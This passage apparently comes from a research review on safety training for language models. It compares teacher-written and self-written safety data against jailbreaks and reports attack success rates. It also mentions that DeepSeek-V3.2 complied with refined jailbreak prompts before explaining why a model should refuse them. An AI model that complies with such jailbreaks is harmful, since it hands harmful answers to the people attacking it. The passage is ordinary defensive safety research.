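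None of these training experiments rewarded a model for its own verdicts on code security. The students in *SecPI* and *CyberForge* that learned from their own examples did improve, but a structured security prompt guided those in *SecPI*, and execution tests filtered the examples in *CyberForge*.

### Learning from itself or from a stronger model

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares training data from a stronger teacher with data that the student wrote itself. It studies jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, so the results may not carry over to code. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. Before safety training, an average of 66.7% of attacks succeeded across four benchmarks.

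After training on 1,000 examples from DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate fell to 6.7%. With ThinkSafe, a method in which the student writes its own safety reasoning, it fell only to 31.3%. But two other datasets written by teachers did worse than ThinkSafe, at 46.9% and 70.5%, so having a teacher didn't guarantee a better result. Unlike the others, the DeepSeek-V3.2 dataset used jailbreak prompts refined until they succeeded against that model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a stronger teacher from that of harder examples.

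In a sense, DeepSeek-V3.2 was also learning from its own failures. It had complied with each of these attacks before explaining how the attack worked and why a model should refuse. For the explanation, it was prompted to look for hidden harmful intent, much as a model doing a security review is prompted to look for flaws it overlooked while writing the code.
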